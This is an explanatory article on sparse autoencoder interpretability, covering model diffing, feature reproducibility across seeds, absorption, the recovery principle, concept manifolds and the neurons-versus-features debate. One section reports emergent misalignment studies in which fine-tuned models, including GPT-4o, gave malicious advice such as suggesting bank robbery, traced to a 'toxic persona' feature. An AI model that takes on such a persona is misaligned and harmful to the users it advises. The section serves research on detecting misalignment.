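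The comparison showed that Grok-4's replies often clarify ambiguities, but it doesn't show what Grok-4 represents internally, because every activation in that study came from Llama. Likewise, a feature for surprise in the headlines shows how OpenAI's embedding model represents them, not what the people who clicked thought or felt.

The reader model also limits what we can discover. If Llama doesn't represent a property, or the SAE has no feature for it, the property can't appear on the list, however common it is in the texts. A feature may also be hard to find because it has no label. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that Goodfire had removed some of the harmful ones. Someone searching a dataset for harmful content might therefore miss those features.

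We can learn more when the model reading a text also wrote it. A transformer computes the same activation vectors for a text whether it is writing or reading it, as long as the preceding text is the same. So if we give Llama its own reply together with the original conversation, we see the features that were active as it wrote the reply. The features may be different if we leave out the prompt.

### Comparing a model with itself

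To find out what has changed inside a model, we can run the same prompts through it before and after fine-tuning. For each feature, we calculate

change = average activation after − average activation before

and look at the features that rose most. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this to study a strange result. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team found that bad advice has the same effect. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

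The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activations rose most. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that most strongly made it misaligned while keeping it coherent. Turning the same features down made the misaligned models behave better.

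The team called the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on prompts that try to get the model to play a character without rules. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. The team suggests that GPT-4o had learned such characters from its original training text. In their account, playing one of these characters makes the model more likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the character, and the model then also plays it when answering questions about money.

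When all features were ranked by how much their average activation had risen, the toxic persona feature came only tenth, and the other nine on the final list came between 31st and 573rd. Comparing averages can therefore narrow down the candidates, but steering was needed to find the features that mattered.

The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It was already clearly more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the bad behavior and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked the features using the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were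 still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize them among the others.

### Repeating the comparison on open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. This removes the changes that any training in a field such as medicine would cause and leaves those specific to the harmful advice.

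Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had nothing to do with misalignment. Many responded to the layout of a conversation or to particular tokens. But in all four models, the list included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while features for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant had fallen. The team picked 126 features, mainly by their labels, and steered with each. Only 25 made a model misaligned while leaving it coherent, and how much a feature had risen didn't predict how well steering with it worked.

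Strong steering might make any model behave badly, so the team also tried 50 random features from the same lists in three of the models. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the features picked by hand. The most effective single feature, for a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, reached 62 percent, compared with the 35 percent caused by fine-tuning. The method can only detect changes in features that the SAE already has, so it would miss a feature that first formed during fine-tuning.

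The team then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation, so that a single strongly activating word wouldn't put a document at the top. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. If the models had learned these personas from such documents, fine-tuning on more of them might elicit the personas.

Fine-tuning on the documents produced few misaligned answers and often made the models incoherent, even after a language model had cleaned up the documents and paired them with suitable prompts. Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on these made 10 percent of its answers misaligned, compared with 4 percent when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

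## Whether retraining finds the same features

Most of the findings so far each come from a single dictionary. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, for example, is one of 2.1 million features from one training run. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If features belong to the model rather than to the SAE, a second run with a new seed should find them again.

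### Matching features from two runs

An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run has no particular connection to feature 12 in another. Researchers instead count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is above a threshold, usually 0.7. That is an angle of about 45 degrees, much closer than chance would typically produce in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a similarity typically within about 0.04 of zero.

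Suppose one run has features for pirate speech and sailing, and a second run has two features, P and Q, with these similarities:

| Invented example | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Sailing | 0.78 | 0.30 |

We could match each feature with its nearest neighbor, which pairs both pirate speech and sailing with P. Or we could require each feature to have a different match and choose the pairing with the highest average similarity, which pairs pirate speech with Q and sailing with P. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, both features count as found again under either method. At 0.8, only pirate speech counts under the first method, and neither feature counts under the second.

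Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features in real dictionaries. The threshold mattered more. Raising it made fewer features count as reproducible in every type of SAE they compared, but didn't change how the types ranked.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed. A feature counted as shared if comparing directions and comparing encoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other run, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. Across nine runs, about 35 percent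 of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

The features that did not reappear had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss features that a person would find useful.

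Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they checked how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which leveled off at around 8 percent.

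The type of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for the same layer show:

| SAE | Active per token (L0) | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more reproducible. Earlier studies had reported that more than 90 percent of features were shared between runs on GPT-2, but they used this older design and smaller dictionaries.

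### What the unstable features are

The unstable features matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4 percent of the labels for unstable features and 32 percent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell which group a feature belonged to from its label alone 88 percent of the time. This pattern suggests that a feature for the letters "arr" would be less likely to reappear than one for phrases a pirate would use.

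One possible explanation is that different runs use different directions to describe the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point anywhere, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself matched across runs better than chance would predict.

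In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. But the unstable features spread over roughly 60 percent of the available dimensions, far more than a single plane, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. The team doesn't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

Combining several runs can make a dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from independent runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

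### Splitting a feature into several

Retraining with a larger dictionary can replace a feature with several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for pirate speech, while a larger one has separate features for pirate greetings ("Ahoy, matey"), threats ("Ye'll walk the plank") and nautical terms ("Hoist the mainsail"). In SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in one of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million.

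Splitting needn't be a problem if we know about all three pirate features, because we can count a reply as pirate speech when any of them is active.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. They trained a probe on the best feature for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had split the letter L into one feature for lowercase and another for uppercase.

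### The "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

The same team found a less obvious problem in another SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One of its features is active on most words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but is inactive on "short", even though Gemma can spell the word. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

The team named this problem feature absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce it. Absorption can lower an SAE's L1 penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the vector for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE can reconstruct that vector with both features at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum, it can reconstruct the same vector alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature can then stay off,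 so anyone using it to find words that start with S will miss "short".

Absorption happens when one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with an initial S. In artificial data with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one.

To check that absorption was responsible in Gemma, the team removed the "short" feature while the model was naming the word's first letter. This lowered the score of the correct letter far more than removing any other feature did. They then removed the part of the feature's direction that points toward "starts with S" and repeated the test, and the effect almost vanished.

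For each letter, they calculated

absorption rate = words with an absorbed first letter / words the probe classifies correctly

A word counts as absorbed if all the main features for its letter are inactive, the probe still identifies the letter correctly, and one other feature that points slightly toward the letter has by far the largest effect on the answer. The team found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The true rates are probably higher, because the formula excludes cases where several features absorb the letter together or where the main feature is weakened but still active.

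Allowing more active features isn't a complete solution. First-letter features tended to have high specificity but low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. None of these SAEs performed as well as an ordinary probe.

### The case against canonical units

Features can split in a larger dictionary, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size is the right one. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

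One test of completeness is to move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing some information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In a test with two GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, features from the larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction if their similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. There were 657 such features, including one for the phrase "make sure". So larger dictionaries capture some information that smaller ones miss, as well as dividing up what smaller ones already have.

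To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time.

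Training for sparsity favors features that combine concepts. To describe shapes in three colors and three forms, a dictionary can have six features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, it can use just one at a time, such as "blue square". A large dictionary has room for these combined features, so it can end up with features for "pirate greeting" and "pirate threat" but none for pirate speech in general.

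The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their features are not atomic. The second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the other 45 percent could include what is specific to Einstein. The study also tested only two small models, and none of its dictionaries were close in size to those trained on Claude. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

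### Models with random weights

Retraining shows whether a result is repeatable, but a repeatable result may have nothing to do with what the model learned. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on models with random weights. Heap and colleagues found high label scores for such models. A model with random weights still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, which helps explain those scores. When the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell to near chance.

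Other measures do better at telling the two kinds of model apart:

| Measure | Trained model compared with random weights |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing scores of labels (Heap and colleagues) | often similar, especially in larger models |
| Automated interpretability (Karvonen and colleagues) | slightly higher |
| Detecting a concept with a few features (Karvonen and colleagues) | clearly higher |
| Removing a spurious correlation (Karvonen and colleagues) | clearly higher |
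| Targeted probe perturbation (Karvonen and colleagues) | lower |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature (Heap and colleagues) | increases in later layers only in the trained model |
| Share of features that reappear with a new seed (Gerasimov and colleagues) | far higher |

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the comparison for targeted probe perturbation may be misleading, because probes on the random model are much less accurate to begin with. The same problem affects concept detection, because a random model's activations contain less usable information for any method. A higher score for the trained model is therefore partly due to the model rather than the SAE.

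The last two rows are more informative about individual features. A feature that is active on many different tokens and keeps reappearing across training runs is unlikely to come from the tokenizer alone.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The opposite control keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this control on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first froze every feature's direction at its random starting value, the second froze the encoder weights instead, and the third let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

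The third version, called soft-frozen, did almost as well as a normal SAE. Its labels were 87 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for the normal SAE. The best single feature for a concept detected it with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent. On RAVEL, the test of moving Paris to Japan without changing its language, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.

This doesn't show that random directions work as well as learned ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely different target, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity to that target within about 0.02 of zero. The encoder was also free to learn. The versions with fully fixed parts did worse, explaining about 60 percent of the variance instead of 85 and scoring around 0.6 on RAVEL.

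But the experiment does show that these tests depend little on exact directions. With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. RAVEL also trains a selection of features for each edit, so it can combine many imprecise directions. Steering with one feature at a time is a harder test. In an earlier control by Paulo and colleagues, features with entirely random directions had no interpretable effect on the output, even in late layers, where the effects of real features were easiest to interpret.

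Matching features across seeds should also detect a soft-frozen dictionary. If two runs started a feature in unrelated random directions and moved it toward the same target, the final directions would have a similarity of only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold for a match.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

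### The recovery principle

That last result looks like a failure, but it is close to what a theory from October 2026 predicts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg assume that a model does have a fixed list of atomic features. They prove that an SAE too small to hold the whole list should still recover the most common ones, and that a larger SAE should recover more of the list. They call this the recovery principle. In a dictionary with m features, it guarantees recovery of an atomic feature if

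its frequency ≥ C × the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common

where C is a constant. The proof requires that the SAE use the right number of active features and that no two atomic features always occur together, though a second version allows for general and specific features. The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many features. In the authors' simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the guarantee requires.

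Under this theory, two dictionaries can differ a great deal and still both contain real features. It makes three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain both general features and the specific ones they split into.

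The third prediction is that a feature can seem to disappear in a larger dictionary and return in a still larger one. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for pirate speech. A medium one might replace it with three mixtures: pirate speech plus greetings, pirate speech plus threats, and pirate speech plus nautical terms. None of these is active on all pirate speech, so the general feature seems to have disappeared. A still larger dictionary has room for separate features for pirate speech, greetings, threats, and nautical terms, so the general pirate speech feature returns.

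### Tests from 512 to 131,072 features

The team tested the predictions on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. They trained SAEs on vectors for 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 features, and used a threshold of 0.7.

In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73 percent of features for the Google model and 69 percent for the other model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the team compared activations rather than directions, the figures were 60 and 66 percent. This supports the first prediction, but 70 percent of 4,096 features equals only about 2 percent of the largest dictionary, so it is little evidence of whether the rest of that dictionary is reproducible.

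The test of the second prediction compared dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of dictionaries shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data varies most, usually produced no matches and never more than 15 percent. Similarity between the texts therefore doesn't fully explain the overlap.

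For the third, they looked for features that matched known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, both general and specific concepts were matched best by features in the two largest dictionaries. The table shows how often the best feature for words starting with "a" was active on words with each of four beginnings.

| Features in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
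|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features had taken over most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", much like the "short" feature in Gemma. In the largest dictionary, the general feature returned alongside the specific ones. But the larger dictionaries also had a higher limit on active features per text, and when the team gave the smaller ones the same limit, the dip disappeared. In this example, the limit seems to matter more than dictionary size.

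### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues had already found something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), they compared how often the concept's name appears in text with whether the dictionary had a feature for that concept. Common concepts nearly always had one. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its name's frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features.

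If pirate speech followed the same rule and made up one token in 5 million, the 4-million dictionary, with about 2.7 million live features, would probably lack a feature for it, while the 34-million one, with almost 12 million, would probably have one. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features. Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all.

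This fits the recovery principle, but it doesn't test whether the features are atomic, because the team looked only for features whose labels named the concept. They also couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in Claude's training text or in the SAE's, since the two were very similar.

### From embedding models to chat models

The tests of the recovery principle used one embedding per text, so they apply most directly to SAEs that do the same, such as those in HypotheSAEs. In a chat model, each token's vector must help predict the next token as well as represent the preceding text. An embedding model may therefore lack some of a chat model's features, such as one for answering in pirate speech, because it doesn't generate replies.

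Results from language models only partly agree with the theory. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg recommend larger dictionaries with enough active features, and suspect that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude allowed too few. But Paulo and Belrose found that two SAE training runs on Pythia shared a smaller percentage of their features when the dictionary was larger, and also when more features were active. The result for larger dictionaries doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts that the number of recovered features will grow, not the percentage. The result for more active features is harder to reconcile with the theory, unless the SAEs already had more active features than they needed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest the residual stream as a natural place to test their predictions next.

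## What the dictionary leaves out, and other ways to read activations

The recovery principle assumes that activation vectors are sparse sums of features from a fixed list, but even good dictionaries reproduce only part of each vector. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and the TopK SAEs for GPT-2 left about 10 to 14 percent. The remainder may consist of features that a larger dictionary would include, or of structure that a list of directions describes badly.

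### What is in the reconstruction error

If a dictionary has no feature for pirate speech, the pirate direction ends up in the reconstruction error on pirate text. The direction's strength is roughly a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, so a linear regression on that vector can predict this part of the error.

The encoder's mistakes are harder to predict. In the three-arrow example with the original encoder weights, the error is zero when one arrow is present and half the vector when two are present. A linear formula that gives zero for each arrow must also give zero for their sum, so it can't match both cases.

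*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear regression could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same texts as smaller ones. The half that the regression couldn't predict contained fewer features still to be learned, but it accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions. A larger dictionary should therefore remove some of the error, but there is less reason to expect it to remove that half.

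Even a modest error can raise a model's loss as much as a large cut in training compute would, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.3, for instance, a rise from 3.0 to 3.42 would be like training with about 1/25 of the compute. In the earlier example, the same rise counted as recovering 79 percent of the loss. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply, but noted that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

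### Days of the week in a circle

A single direction suits a concept that is present to a greater or lesser degree, but the days of the week form a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges its vectors for the days in a circle. They also found curves or surfaces for temperatures, ages, years and colors, and they call such shapes manifolds.

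Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. An SAE could represent them with three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, or with a separate feature for each day.

| Day | Three shared features | Seven separate features |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 0, 0 | "Monday" at 1 |
| Tuesday | 1.07, 0.90, 0 | "Tuesday" at 1 |
| Wednesday | 0.34, 1.13, 0 | "Wednesday" at 1 |

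Both versions reconstruct every day exactly. But the L1 penalty for Tuesday is nearly 2λ with the shared features and λ with the separate ones, so training favors separate features if the dictionary has room for them.

Someone reading the feature list would then find seven accurately labeled features and no sign that the days form a circle. They might also steer the model badly. Adding the Thursday feature at strength 1 to the vector for Monday gives a vector that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday and is less than half as long as the circle's radius. The model may never produce a vector like that on ordinary text.

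When Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama from the average vector for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They got similar results when Llama had to name a color or describe a temperature. These results are evidence that the model uses these shapes.

To see how real SAEs handle the shapes, the team trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama and analyzed only those SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. The reconstruction of a shape kept improving as the team added features, well past the number of dimensions the shape occupied, because the SAEs had spread each shape over many partly redundant features. The team calls this dilution. In the ideal case, which they call capture, one small group of features would reconstruct the whole shape.

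Most SAEs had some features for the last digit of a calendar year, active every ten years, and others for the decade. An SAE might therefore represent 1984 as "ends in 4" plus "the 1980s". Both labels would be correct, but neither shows that 1984 comes just before 1985.

In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active at a time. They split the shapes among unrelated groups of features when fewer were active, and diluted them when more were. An L0 that works well for one shape may therefore work poorly for a shape with more dimensions.

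Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved shapes could explain several known problems with SAEs. For example, two training runs might divide the same circle at different points and learn different but equally valid features. This fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found with artificial data, where the features for a plane rarely reappeared although the plane itself did.

### Finding features that belong together

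A reader could recover the circle by finding out which features belong to it. Grouping features with similar directions is an obvious way to start, but days on opposite sides of the circle have nearly opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at when features are active instead. For each feature i, they set sᵢ to 1 if it is active and to −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

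P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Separate features for Monday and Tuesday would exclude each other, while features that jointly reconstruct a whole shape would be active together. The method groups features with a strong J of either sign, so it can detect both arrangements.

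The team compared five ways of measuring the connection between features in a small test with only nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simple measure of how often features are active together gave the clearest groups, while similarity of directions failed.

When applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups of features for temperature, colors and political bias. It also found a group the team hadn't been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The team still calls the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

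### Features spread over several layers

A model can also build up a concept over several layers. Suppose the MLPs in layers 10, 20 and 30 each add one unit of the pirate direction to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the output of layer 20's MLP receives only one unit. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 20 receives two, but its feature doesn't show which layers added them. Neither SAE receives the unit that layer 30 adds.

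Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that using the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced the hard-to-predict part of the error more than choosing the active features with a slower, more careful algorithm did. So some of what is missing from one layer's dictionary may be easier to find in another's.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of individual neurons to other layers to test whether directions keep their meaning across layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that a model may use much the same directions throughout, even if a concept is complete at only some layers.

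### Anthropic's comparison with neurons

All of this work on dictionaries is based on the premise that a model's own neurons are too hard to read. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from the 1-million-feature SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet and compared each one's activations with those of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the sampled features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they read the texts that activated the feature and the neuron in some of these pairs, they found almost no resemblance.

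A low correlation rules out a close match between a neuron and a feature, but the neuron could still respond to everything the feature does. Suppose a pirate feature and a neuron are each either on or off, and the neuron is on for every pirate token and for nine times as many other tokens. Their correlation is then about 0.32. If the neuron were also on for enough additional tokens, the correlation would fall below 0.3.

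The team also checked whether the neurons themselves were readable. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use each explanation to predict activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

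This is good evidence that SAE features were easier to label than neurons with 2024 methods, but weaker evidence that neurons have no simple description. The explanations were based on texts that activate a neuron, and its effect on the output might be simpler to describe than those texts.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition. Cammarata had earlier helped find the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons, in the image model InceptionV1. One of the model's neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

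Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In the new model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the old model to mix unrelated concepts, changing the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have helped so much. Models across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for particular kinds.

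The argument also concerns a circuit that had seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. Researchers took this as superposition, in which later neurons would recover the car feature from the combination. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

Cammarata proposes that the apparently unrelated triggers of a neuron in a language model often have a shared history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final triggers might call the neuron polysemantic.

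In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each side a pole. About 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Earlier studies rated neurons as much less interpretable. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in a one-layer model a score of 0 out of 14, and a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job, and presents the essay's conclusion as a working hypothesis.

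*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second group for tornadoes.

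AI agents described each neuron, and a model used each description to predict which texts would activate that neuron. The model was right 95 percent of the time, but the alternatives were random texts, which make the test easy, as they do for SAE labels.

In a harder test, the team removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values predicted from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predicted values repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results show that short descriptions can be useful, but they don't show that neurons are easier to read than SAE features from the same model.

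### Objections and further tests

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's estimate could be right even if neurons are the right place to start, because describing a million parts one at a time doesn't explain how they work together.

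A more specific objection concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models.

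The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token, while the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use around 10 to 150 features. This comparison is biased in the SAEs' favor, because their reconstruction error may raise the loss by more than 2.9 percent. Still, explaining one token completely would require reading far more neurons than features.

The same analysis found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent left out neurons that the model uses on every token. With those included, Qwen3.6 keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The author hasn't yet run this check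 on Qwen3.6.

Other results support the case for neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention "John".

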